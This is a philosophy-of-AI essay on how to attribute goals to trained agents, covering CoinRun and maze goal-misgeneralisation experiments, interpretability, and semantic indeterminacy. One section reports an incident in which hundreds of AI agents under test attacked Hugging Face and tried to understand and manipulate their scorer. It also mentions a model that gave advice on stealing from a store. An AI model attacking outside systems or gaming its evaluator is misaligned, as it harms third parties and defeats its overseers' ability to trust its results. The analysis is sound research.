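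The definition of misgeneralisation requires the agent to be optimal for some other utility function, and if any function is allowed, there is always one that rewards the agent for doing exactly what it does. An agent that jumped into every pit in new levels would then count as competently pursuing pits. To distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence, we have to limit which functions count, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would lead us to expect.

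### Explanations from inside the system

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that research on the internal workings of AI systems should aim to identify their propositional attitudes, such as believing that a door is locked or wanting to reach a coin. One of his long-term aims is "thought logging", a running record of what a system believes, wants and considers likely.

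Such a record could help with the CoinRun agent. If nothing inside it responds to coins, it isn't seeing displaced coins and deciding against them. But the methods for finding inner states often depend on a set of examples. A probe trained to detect "coin" on levels where every coin is beside a wall may be detecting walls, so the choice of examples matters just as the choice of a reference class does. Altering the state and watching what the agent does gives better evidence of how the agent uses it. Even then, Chalmers thinks we need a theory of how a system's internal workings and its environment together determine its attitudes. Evidence from inside the system can inform such a theory but does not replace it.

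Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals can be found inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They argue that many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal. The classifier's failure is only weak evidence that goals leave no trace, since a classifier may miss information that is present. Researchers have also redirected maze-solving agents by altering their internal activity, which suggests that some goals do leave a trace.

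The example of a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow is more persuasive. Someone who found the mouse's yellow-detecting state would know which cue it uses, but might still not know whether yellow things or cheese would satisfy its goal. The CoinRun agent that detects only walls raises the same problem.

The Alignment Research Center has suggested a way to use a system's internal workings without first naming its goal. We start with a trusted set of cases and explain why the system behaves as it does in them. Its behaviour in a new case is normal if the same explanation accounts for it, and anomalous otherwise. Suppose a system predicts whether a security camera will show a diamond in a vault. In the trusted cases, the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the system may still predict that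 the camera will show a diamond, but for a different reason.

A case is normal in this sense if the explanation of the trusted cases also covers it, even if it has never occurred before. A case that looks familiar is still anomalous if something else produced it. This is close to Millikan's Normal conditions, with the trusted cases in place of ancestors' successes.

The verdict still depends on which behaviour we want to explain. Suppose the trusted set is the CoinRun training levels and the agent detects only walls. It ran to the right in those levels because it was looking for the wall, and it runs past a displaced coin for the same reason, so its running is normal. But it collected coins in those levels because it was looking for the wall and the coin was there, and the second part of that explanation fails when the coin is elsewhere. Someone therefore has to decide whether to explain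 the running or the coin collecting.

The trusted set can also be wrong. If it includes answers that a language model produced only because they win an evaluator's approval, winning approval becomes part of the normal explanation. We may also have to rely on averages again if the explanation does not cover the whole trusted set. For example, it might account for the system's behaviour in 990 of 1,000 trusted cases, and we would have to decide whether that is enough.

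### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of hidden data called a flag. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete this way. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that most of the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

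The strongest evidence is what the agents did once they had the answers. Before the attack, they had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so an agent that wanted only the flag could have stopped. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, according to Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, the agents kept coordinating and turned to understanding and manipulating the scoring system. They believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for getting the flag by the wrong route, but OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts. Their conduct makes sense only if we attribute this false belief to them along with the goal, as Dennett's stance recommends.

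The agents' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Of 100 agents the investigators examined from the busiest hour for joining, 97 mentioned access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 mentioned finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Understanding or reaching the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and finding solutions or records was the main motive for about 30%.

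These figures are rough because an AI model assigned the motives and the investigators did not have time to check its work in detail. Most of that analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was describing. The two motives also overlap, because an agent might want records of other attempts for what they revealed about the scorer.

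The 60% figure describes the agents that joined in that hour. Including agents from other hours might change it to 50% or 70%, but would not change any individual agent's goal. If one agent joined only to find a solution, learning how the scorer worked would not have achieved that goal, however many of the others joined to learn about the scorer.

Evidence about individual agents comes from how they responded to new information. One coordinating agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs the agents had to exploit. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. Kenton and colleagues look for this sort of adaptation. However, the agent's record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

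A more decisive experiment would be to tell the agents that nothing would read their transcripts. An agent that wanted a passing score should then submit its flag and stop, while one that wanted to explore Hugging Face for its own sake should carry on. But METR could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

The agents probably studied the scorer to get a passing score, but it is less clear whose score mattered to them. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances but might help the others. Several of these agents believed they were already disqualified, and one reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent, which still thought it could pass, had prepared an experiment that would send the others information about the scorer after it finished. Minutes before submitting its work,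 it deleted the experiment because the risk to its own task was too great.

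## The view that no single satisfaction condition is correct

Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face may have wanted a passing score for themselves, and others may have wanted one for the group. If an agent never had to choose between the two, there may be no fact about which one was its real goal. Several philosophers accept this kind of indeterminacy in simple animals. If trained systems are like this too, nobody needs a reference class to select the correct satisfaction condition, because no single condition is correct.

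### Why selection leaves several candidates

In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, Martínez offers a general explanation of why theories based on functions keep producing more than one content. He imagines a creature, Democritus, with a brain mechanism that switches on whenever something orange and round is nearby. Democritus then grabs the object and eats it. Most orange round things around him are peaches, which helps explain why the mechanism spread. When the mechanism is on, it could mean "there is a peach here" or "there is an orange round thing here".

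Suppose his ancestors ate 50 round orange objects (the numbers are invented). Forty-five were peaches, which each added 10 units of fitness, and five were clay balls, which each subtracted 2.

| What the state is a sign of | Correct | False alarms | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaches | 45, worth 10 each | 5, costing 2 each | 440 |
| Orange round things | 50, worth 8.8 each on average | None | 440 |

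Selection depends on the total that accuracy and benefit give together, which is the same under both descriptions. Many other combinations give the same total, so it cannot determine the content. The candidate contents range from what the creature can detect to what benefits it. A theory that favours detectable things tends towards patterns of light on the retina, while one that favours useful things tends towards "unpoisoned food with no predator nearby".

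Martínez proposes building one content out of the candidates rather than concluding that the content is indeterminate. He does this by asking why the properties of being orange, round and nutritious occur together in Democritus's surroundings. They do so because peaches reproduce, so the state represents peaches, and Democritus is mistaken when he grabs a cardboard orange. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, also argues that a suitable theory based on functions can solve the problem.

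Martínez's remedy works less well for CoinRun. The program that generated the training levels placed the coin at the wall, so the closest counterpart of a peach is a coin at the wall. But peaches are a natural kind, whereas this pairing was an accident of one program's design, and the wall contributed nothing to the reward.

### Indeterminacy as a fact about the state

Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, argues that some states have several contents. He points out that philosophers disagree about what a frog's prey-catching state means even before they apply a theory. Some want the content to make sense of the frog's behaviour, which favours "food", while others want it to reflect what the frog can tell apart, which favours "small dark moving thing". Bergman sees no neutral way to decide between these demands, and thinks the best explanation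 of the disagreement is that the state has both contents.

Disagreement alone would be weak evidence that no single satisfaction condition is correct, since philosophers also disagree about questions that have answers. The argument is stronger because the disagreement is limited. Nobody thinks the frog's state is about distant helicopters, and a history of selection explains why only certain candidates are plausible. In Kripke's puzzle about "quus", by contrast, past use alone rules out no future use.

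Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, calls the set of contents whose conditions a state meets its "indeterminacy profile". One of his two tests for a theory that assigns such profiles is theoretical adequacy, which requires contents to do what we expect of them: set a standard for error, make sense of behaviour and indicate how things are. He thinks a profile can do this as a "mosaic" of standards. For example, a frog that snaps at a pellet is right that a speck is there but wrong that an insect is there. The drawback is that correctness then comes in respects and degrees, whereas most philosophers take truth to be all or nothing.

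The other test, extensional adequacy, requires the theory to account for the contents people attribute. A profile explains why one biologist says "fly" and another says "speck", since each picks out part of it. However, the basic theory that Bergman tests also includes the image on the frog's retina in the profile, which hardly anyone accepts. He leaves open whether to tolerate this or narrow the theory.

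In CoinRun, the profile depends on how the agent works. If the agent detects only walls, the wall helps to explain its past successes, as the speck does for the frog, and the coin explains why those successes earned points, so both belong in the profile. If the agent detects coins directly, the wall does not help to explain its successes and does not belong in the profile.

Bergman's arguments concern states that describe the world, and he left desires aside in 2021. Objectives raise an extra difficulty because an agent at a fork may have to give up either the coin or the wall, whereas a description can be right in one respect and wrong in another without any conflict. Although the two candidate objectives never conflicted in training, they do in exactly the cases where someone wants to know which one the agent is pursuing.

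Indeterminacy may also be less common in more sophisticated systems. Bergman imagines a frog that learns to ignore specks that follow the pop of a pellet gun. If its state had meant only "speck", the frog would now be missing specks it ought to register, even though it has become better at feeding itself. It seems more natural to say that the state was about flies or food all along. Bergman argues that states with many sources of evidence and many uses, such as human beliefs, can have a single content. A language model that combines its inner states in many ways might therefore have more determinate objectives than the CoinRun agent.

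### Why this differs from vagueness

Bergman originally defended indeterminacy by comparing it to vagueness, but he gives up the comparison in a later paper. He considers a proposal on which "tall" has a profile containing "at least 179.9 cm", "at least 180.0 cm" and so on. Such a list has to start and stop at exact heights, but "tall" seems to have no exact limits of any kind. Adding profiles of profiles does not help, because a state that met the conditions for both {P, Q} and {Q, R} would have the profile {P, Q, R}.

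He prefers Millikan's explanation that people use "tall" successfully when the person they describe is usefully close to a clear example. "Usefully close" is itself vague, so it is unclear whether any exact height gives the word's meaning. The frog's state, by contrast, clearly meets the conditions for several contents.

### Choosing a content for a purpose

Shea's theory is meant to avoid most of this indeterminacy by assigning the condition that most directly explains how a behaviour became established. The frog's success at catching small dark things explains its survival only if we add that such things are usually nutritious. Egan (2020), in *Content is pragmatic*, objects that the frog's state correlates with small dark things, flies and nutritious objects, and that the frog exploits all three correlations equally. In her view, theorists prefer the explanation with fewer steps because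 they find it clearer, not because of a difference in the frog.

Egan concludes that a content is a "gloss", an informal description that people choose for some purpose. In *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, she matches three glosses of what a frog represents to three purposes. "Fly" suits studying the frog's place in its environment, "food" suits explaining its survival, and "small dark moving thing" suits explaining how the mechanism works.

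Shea replied to her criticism in the same journal. He describes a rat that sets off from a certain place in a maze, finds food and so becomes more likely to take that route again. An inner state active at the starting place may correlate with being there, with a black dot on the floor and with a particular arrangement of visible features. Only the rat's location causes the route to lead to food. The dot could appear in an explanation, but only with the added information that it marks the place. Shea admits that explanations that cite the location are also clearer, but says the causes, not the clarity, fix the content, just as the number of words fixes a text's length even though longer texts tend to be harder to explain.

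Shea's reply is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, and it also weakens Martínez's diagnosis. The total benefit is the same under both descriptions of Democritus's state, but the colour orange provided none of the nourishment. But the reply assumes that content should explain how a behaviour became established. An engineer who wants to predict where the CoinRun agent will go next has a different purpose, for which "wall" is more useful than "coin".

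Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, accepts that we cannot say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, but denies that the answer depends on our interests, because the mechanism and its environment make some attributions better than others. This objection counts against Egan more than against Bergman, whose profiles depend on the creature's history and not on an observer's purpose.

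Mace and Roskies argue in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism* that researchers also need content to find the inner states. Neuroscientists look for brain activity that correlates with some supposed content, then revise their account of both. Similarly, a researcher looking for a "coin" state in the CoinRun network and another looking for a "wall" state would find the same activity if they used only training levels. On levels where the coin had been moved, they might find different activity, so the label each started with could affect which part of the network they studied.

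### Contents we have no words for

Every candidate so far has been something we can name, but Cappelen and Dever (2024) argue in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* that AI systems could have contents that no human language expresses. They imagine a system that searches medical, weather and traffic records to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. Whatever these have in common may fit none of our categories.

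The CoinRun agent might likewise respond to some mixture of edges, brightness and distance travelled that occurred at the end of every training level. Neither "coin" nor "wall" would then translate its objective. The objective could still be determinate, since a content can be definite even if we have no word for it. If we can't choose between the two translations, the reason might simply be that both are wrong.

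What gives a system's states their content might also be unfamiliar. Cappelen and Dever suggest that what the language model GPT-3 means by "snow is white" might depend on how Common Crawl, an archive that supplied text for its training, extracts and stores web pages. They don't think just anything could fix content, so someone who claims that the quartz crystals in a pet rock make it say that it is snowing would have to explain why crystals should matter. They propose testing whether the supposed contents serve the kind of purpose that contents serve for us, such as making sense of how we assess a system's performance.

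We could look for the closest human concept, an approach called "bridging". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent's category agrees with "wall" in 90% of dark levels and 40% of bright ones, and with "coin" in 40% of dark levels and 90% of bright ones. Which translation is better then depends on the mix of dark and bright levels, so we need a reference class again. We could instead invent a word for "whatever this agent's state picks out". That word would be accurate for any mix of levels, but it wouldn't help us predict where the agent will go.

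### What remains settled

Accepting several candidates doesn't leave every run in doubt. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of candidate objectives and $S_c$ the set of outcomes that would satisfy candidate $c$. An outcome $x$ definitely satisfies the objective if it satisfies every candidate,

$$x\in\bigcap_{c\in\mathcal{C}}S_c,$$

and definitely fails if it satisfies none of them. Everything else is unsettled.

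| Run | Coin | Wall | Coin at the wall | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches a coin at the wall | Yes | Yes | Yes | Satisfied |
| Falls into a pit before reaching a coin or the wall | No | No | No | Not satisfied |
| Passes a displaced coin and reaches the bare wall | No | Yes | No | Unsettled |
| Takes a displaced coin, then falls into a pit | Yes | No | No | Unsettled |

None of these verdicts depends on how common that kind of run is. If 30 of 1,000 levels have displaced coins, up to 30 runs can be unsettled, and if 900 do, up to 900 can be, but the verdict on any particular run is the same in both cases.

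The verdicts depend on which candidates we list. If we added "the clock advances", which every run achieves, even the verdict on the fall into the pit would be unsettled. Bergman limits the list by asking what explains past success, which doesn't require a success rate. If we instead listed whatever the agent typically achieves, we would again have to choose a population and a threshold. Accepting indeterminacy therefore removes the need for a reference class only if we choose the candidates by something other than frequency.

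Ranking the candidates can also bring back the reference class. Bergman suggests scoring each content by how reliably the state indicates it and how well it makes sense of the behaviour. In the example of Democritus, an orange round thing is present every time he eats and a peach is present 90% of the time, but he gains more on average when the object is a peach. In an orchard with more clay balls, both the 90% and his average gain from orange round things would fall, although the two candidates would stay the same.

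On Egan's view, an interpreter has to declare a purpose, and only some purposes involve a population. Estimating how often the agent will fail after release involves one, but explaining why training kept its habit of running to the right need not. The interpreter should also declare the purpose before the run. Otherwise a company could interpret the objective as "coin" whenever the agent gets the coin and as "wall" whenever it reaches the wall, and report hardly any failures.

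### Prediction without a unique goal

This view may not help people who must predict a system's behaviour, because the cases it leaves unsettled can be the ones that matter most. Suppose a language model's objective is indeterminate between telling the truth and saying what an evaluator would approve of. A hospital that relies on the model for answers nobody can check still needs to know what the model will say.

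Defenders of this view reply that prediction requires knowing the system's dispositions, but not assigning it a unique content. Egan holds that scientists can say all they need to in causal terms about how a toad recognises prey, without calling anything a representation. Similarly, if we know that the CoinRun agent runs right until it detects a wall, and that coins have no effect on it, we can predict that it will run past a displaced coin. Assigning it a single content could even mislead us, if we chose the coin because training rewarded reaching it.

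Nobody can test every disposition, though, and attributing a goal helps us predict behaviour in new situations. If an agent has found its way round many different obstacles to reach a wall, we have good reason to expect that it will get round a new obstacle because it wants to reach the wall. That prediction relies on how the agent has adapted before, and it holds even if the coin is an equally good candidate for the content of its objective. Where the candidates would lead to different behaviour and nobody has tested the agent, we have to run the test or examine the mechanism.

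We also can't tell from dispositions which outcomes count as successes, as Shea points out in his reply to Egan. When the agent reaches a bare wall, someone who accepts indeterminacy cannot say it has failed by its own standard, though the designers can still say it has failed by theirs, since they wanted the coin.

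## What experiments on misgeneralised goals show

Most of the earlier figures for the CoinRun agent are invented, and the real agent differs slightly from the one they describe. Langosco and colleagues, who first demonstrated goal misgeneralisation experimentally, trained the real agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels before moving the coin to random places. They also tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall or only moving right, since both produce the same behaviour when the wall is solid. When they made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 runs in which it got that far.

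An agent whose goal was the wall should have stopped there or turned back. "The wall" is a convenient name for the unintended objective, but "as far right as possible" describes the agent's behaviour better. Nobody could have discovered this by counting results in the training levels, because none of those levels had a wall the agent could pass through.

Another part of the same system points to a different objective. The training method uses an "actor", which chooses the moves, and a "critic", which estimates future reward and so helps to train the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept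 going. Anyone inferring the agent's objective from its mechanism therefore has to specify which part they are using. The actor is the better guide to what the agent will do, because it chooses the moves, but the critic's estimates help explain how the actor came to be as it is.

### Coins collected by accident

The real agent picks up displaced coins far more often than the invented agent does. The later paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin's position was random. Under the statistical view with a threshold of 50%, the coin would count as one of the agent's objectives.

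But a baseline agent got the coin in 55.50% of the levels, and the paper suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues repeated the original experiment and found that the agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible. It was apparently bumping into coins on its way to the end of the level.

Comparing an agent's behaviour when the coin is visible and when it is invisible is more useful than comparing the agent with a program that presses buttons at random. A random program rarely gets far, so almost any competent agent will collect more coins, even one that isn't pursuing them. Making the coin invisible changes only whether the agent can see it. A defender of the statistical view could adopt this comparison, but the test would then depend mainly on what the agent responds to and much less on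 what it typically achieves.

### Corners, colours and keys

The other experiments by Langosco and colleagues used mazes. In one, a mouse earned its reward by reaching cheese that was always in the top right corner during training. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner, which is the same pattern as in CoinRun.

In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random position. At test time, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked the way. This case is harder than CoinRun for theories based on what training selected for. In CoinRun, the reward came from touching the coin, not the wall. Here the rewarded object was both yellow and a line, and there is no evidence in the training record that either property did more to produce the reward.

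The designers' intentions do not obviously help either. Langosco and colleagues say only that the result is goal misgeneralisation if the agent was meant to collect lines and not gems. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, describing the same experiment, assume the agent was meant to go by shape. If the designers had said they wanted yellow things, the same 89% would have been a success.

In the last maze, the agent needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening them. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it was worth picking up every key. At test time there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

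Collecting keys helped to earn the reward in training, whereas reaching the wall in CoinRun never did, so we cannot use Sober's distinction to dismiss the keys as a side effect. On Papineau's preference for the most immediate effect, key-collecting behaviour may well be for getting keys, and the agent succeeds when it picks up a useless sixth key. If we choose the next effect instead, the behaviour is for opening chests and the sixth key is a waste of time. The agent's trips to the display are hard to describe as a success on either account, unless the pictures count as keys.

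### How many displaced coins it takes

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on different mixtures of levels. When the coin was placed randomly in only 2% of the training levels, the agents ran past displaced coins much less often, and larger shares reduced this further. A real network trained with 3% of coins displaced would therefore probably have learned to look for coins, unlike the invented agent, which still ran to the wall.

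This does not give a general rule for how much variation in training will change an agent's objective. When Shah and colleagues spread the coins evenly over the last fifth of each training level, their agents could find coins anywhere. The maze agents were slower to change. As Langosco and colleagues enlarged the area where the cheese might appear, the agents performed better but kept using location as a guide until the area was quite large. Frequencies in training thus influence which objective an agent acquires, but, as with Papineau's eagles, the objective need not include those frequencies.

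### Goals that depend on the setting

Shah and colleagues distinguish three objectives. The "ideal objective" is the goal the designers have in mind, the "design objective" is the goal given by the scoring function, and the "revealed objective" is the goal that best describes what the system does. By their definition, a system can have different revealed objectives in different settings, so there is no unique revealed objective. Specifying the setting avoids contradiction, but it leaves open which setting, if any, shows the goal the system had all along.

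An example from Shah and colleagues suggests that the candidate goals may form a continuous range. An agent earns a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields protect it but earn nothing. They trained the agent on runs of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present, and then tested it on runs of 200 steps, in which it often destroyed all the monsters partway through. It kept collecting shields it no longer needed, though less eagerly than an agent that always preferred shields to apples would have. Its behaviour doesn't quite fit either "always prefer shields" or "prefer shields while there are monsters".

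A theory based on functions handles this case well. Collecting shields persisted because shields stopped monsters, so when there are no monsters, the behaviour cannot serve its function. This is true even though monsters are absent for most of a long run.

One argument that the CoinRun agent's behaviour is for coins, not points, was that an agent that never sees its score cannot respond to it. Shah and colleagues studied another agent that casts some doubt on this argument. This agent could see its past rewards. It had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training a partner showed it the way. At test time the partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, and the agent followed it, losing more and more points even though it could see the losses. Having the score among its inputs evidently did not make the score its goal, at least judging by what it did next.

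Sometimes it is unclear even what training rewarded. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to be informative even when the answer was harmful, because nearly all its training questions were innocent. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred harmful answers too. In that case the model was doing what training rewarded, and the example is not goal misgeneralisation by Shah and colleagues' definition, although the answer would still be a failure by the standard of OpenAI's announced purpose.

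### Training on the worst level

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested smaller shares of distinguishing levels than Langosco and colleagues had. They built three tasks on a 13-by-13 grid, each with a true goal that earned the reward and a proxy goal that never did.

| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese anywhere |
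| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese on the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The labels are approximate. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, for example, moving the cheese doesn't distinguish one policy from another, because every policy fails. The share of distinguishing levels in training ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison.

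The standard method, domain randomisation, draws training levels at random from a fixed mixture, so each kind of level counts in proportion to how often it occurs. With this method, agents pursued the proxy until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and keys tasks, and about 1% in the dish task. Below those shares, their return on the true goal in distinguishing levels was low and their return on the proxy goal was high. They still did well in ordinary levels, so they had not simply become incompetent. (In the keys task, the measure of the proxy was the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. There are only three chests to open, so a mouse with more than three keys has probably collected too many.)

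Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a matching theorem for returns between 0 and 1. They assume that training can stop at any policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. If the share of distinguishing levels is at most $\varepsilon$, at least one of those policies pursues the proxy everywhere. Training may therefore produce such a policy, but they don't prove that it will.

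The alternative is to train on levels where the agent has the most room for improvement. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy for that level:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

A minimax regret policy makes its largest regret as small as possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum, its average return on the true goal is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, for any mixture of the permitted levels it may later be run on.

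The invented example has a thousand levels, 30 of which have displaced coins. If a coin is worth one point and the best possible agent gets it 99% of the time in either kind of level, the wall-running agent's average regret is the shortfall of about 0.024 calculated earlier. Its worst-case regret, in a level with a displaced coin, is $0.99-0.20=0.79$. If only one level in a million had a displaced coin, the average would fall to less than a millionth of a point, but the worst case would still be 0.79.

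In practice, an adversary program has to find the bad levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two such programs. The simpler one stores levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly, but it can only store levels that the original mixture has produced. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small changes to the levels it stores. In the main experiments, these changes could produce distinguishing levels only from levels that were already distinguishing. Each program was tested with regret estimated from the best score the agent had achieved in a level, and with regret estimated from the exact best possible score.

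In the corner task, when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, both programs produced agents that went for the cheese, while domain randomisation failed. ACCEL with exact calculation avoided misgeneralisation in all three tasks at every share above zero, even one in 100,000. With the cruder estimates, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation on keys and chests. High scores are hard to get by chance when chests are scarce, so the program underestimated how much better the agent could have done. Rarity therefore still affected training, even though it is not part of the ideal standard.

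A further experiment shows that frequency is only one of several influences. The mouse in the dish task sees the level as a stack of grids, and in the main experiments six grids showed the dish and one showed the cheese. When only one grid showed the dish, even domain randomisation was fairly resistant to misgeneralisation at small shares. The two versions used the same mixture of levels and differed only in how prominent the dish was.

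### Which levels are allowed

Minimax regret is calculated without weighting the levels, but someone still has to decide which levels to include. If every permitted level has the coin at the wall, the agent that runs to the wall has zero regret.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show how much this decision can matter. In one version, ACCEL could move the cheese anywhere, and it prevented misgeneralisation even when the original mixture contained no distinguishing levels. Whoever wrote the editing rule had, in effect, decided that a maze with the cheese away from the corner was a proper maze. A different measure of the worst case can also select useless levels. When the adversary looked for levels with the lowest score rather than the highest regret, mazes with unreachable cheese made up about 80% of its store for most training mixtures, and the mouse learned very little. Regret ignores such mazes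 because no policy could have done better on them.

How we group levels also affects the regret we calculate. The figure of 0.79 assumes that the agent has a 20% chance of getting the coin in every level where the coin is displaced. If the agent instead always gets the coin in one such level out of five, where the coin lies directly in its path, and never gets it in the others, its average success rate is still 20%, but its regret in the worst level is 0.99.

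Regret and distinguishing levels are both defined relative to a true goal that is taken as given. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable even in rare levels. But one could try to reverse their method and define an agent's objective as the candidate goal for which its worst-case regret is smallest.

The table applies this rule to the wall-running agent. It includes the pit levels described earlier, in which the agent gets the coin 97% of the time and reaches the wall 40% of the time. The best possible rate is again 99% for each candidate.

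| Permitted levels | Worst regret for "coin" | Worst regret for "wall" | Worst regret for "coin or wall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin at the wall, or displaced | 0.79 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin at the wall, or before a pit | 0.02 | 0.59 | At most 0.02 |
| All of these | 0.79 | 0.59 | At most 0.02 |

None of these numbers depends on how common each kind of level is, which is an advantage over success rates. But the rule selects the wall on the second set of levels, ranks the coin above the wall on the third, and never rules out "coin or wall". We therefore still need a reason to allow some levels and candidates and not others, and the regrets can't provide one.

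### Cheese inside the network

When an agent ignores its reward, its behaviour alone doesn't show whether it failed to notice the reward. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained. During training, the cheese had been somewhere in the top right five-by-five block of squares, so the agent had to find it within that block and could not always score by going to the same square.

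Mini and colleagues first tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separate, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. That figure is relative to a particular reference class, because they had left out mazes without such a fork and mazes with the cheese in its usual area. A simple statistical model using three measures of distance correctly predicted 82.4% of the time whether the agent would reach the cheese. The agent was more likely to reach cheese that was close in a straight line, even allowing for how far it had to walk. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the circumstances determine which one it pursues.

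About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 small grids, or channels. In 11 of these, activity is high at the place corresponding to the cheese. To test whether the agent uses these channels, Mini and colleagues replaced their activity with activity recorded in a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. This suggests that the channels affect behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the position of the cheese.

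Changing a single number out of 32,768 was often enough to send the agent to a chosen square, past the real cheese. This worked less well for squares far from the usual route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese worked better than altering all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also carry information about its position.

Such interventions produce clear errors that we can identify without surveying normal cases. If an experimenter sets the activity for an empty square and the agent goes there, it is natural to say that the network has misrepresented where the cheese is. Theories based on response and those based on past use can agree on this, because the channels respond to cheese and cheese earned the reward. The results also count against the simple explanation that the agent goes to the corner because it can't detect cheese.

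Finding a map of the cheese's location inside the network doesn't settle what the agent wants, because the map would be just as useful to an agent that avoided cheese. We also have to look at how the network uses it. Mini and colleagues measured the difference in the network's activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese. But the subtraction often had the same effect as stopping the network from seeing the cheese, so the agent may have ignored the cheese because it couldn't detect it, rather than because it no longer wanted it.

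### A different goal, or a mistake about the same one

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) states as a fact that the CoinRun agent learned the goal "go to the end of the level". The rival description is that the agent seeks coins and has something like a false belief that they are always on the far right.

The experiments are consistent with the agent wanting coins but being wrong about where they are, and also with it having a different goal. An agent that wants coins and expects them on the right will run past a coin it does not recognise, and it will run through a permeable wall if it expects the coin to be further on. Making coins invisible won't affect it if it finds them by position. Retraining does little to settle which description is right. If the agent seeks coins after a few hundred levels with displaced coins, it may have acquired a new goal, or it may have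 learned where to look for what it already wanted.

Shah and colleagues count a system as misgeneralising its goal only if it is capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, which they provisionally define as learning the task quickly with a little extra training. This excludes agents that are simply incapable, such as their sphere-visiting agent, which got stuck near the top of the map when they turned its view upside down. But an agent that pursues coins and mistakenly expects them at the end of the level may also learn quickly, so the test may not distinguish it from an agent with a different goal.

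The maze agent makes the false-belief description harder to maintain, because the network has a working representation of the cheese's location even in mazes where the agent goes to the corner. A defender of that description could say that distant cheese registers too weakly, or that the agent expects to find more cheese in the corner. These suggestions can be partly tested, for example by strengthening the signal from distant cheese. But that test would show only how strong the signal must be to redirect the agent to the cheese, and the agent might need a stronger signal either because it perceives distant cheese poorly or because its desire for cheese is weak.

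The distinction is easiest to draw for an agent that plans. Ngo and colleagues consider a system with one component that predicts the outcomes of its actions and another that scores those outcomes. Improving the predictions should make the agent behave more as intended if the predictions were at fault, but will make it more effective at pursuing the wrong thing if the scores were at fault. The CoinRun agent has no such division, because its network maps an image of the level directly to a move. Even in a planner, the scoring component has to recognise outcomes before it can score them. If it gives a high score to an image of a bare wall, the agent may value walls, or it may value coins and take the wall as a sign of a coin.
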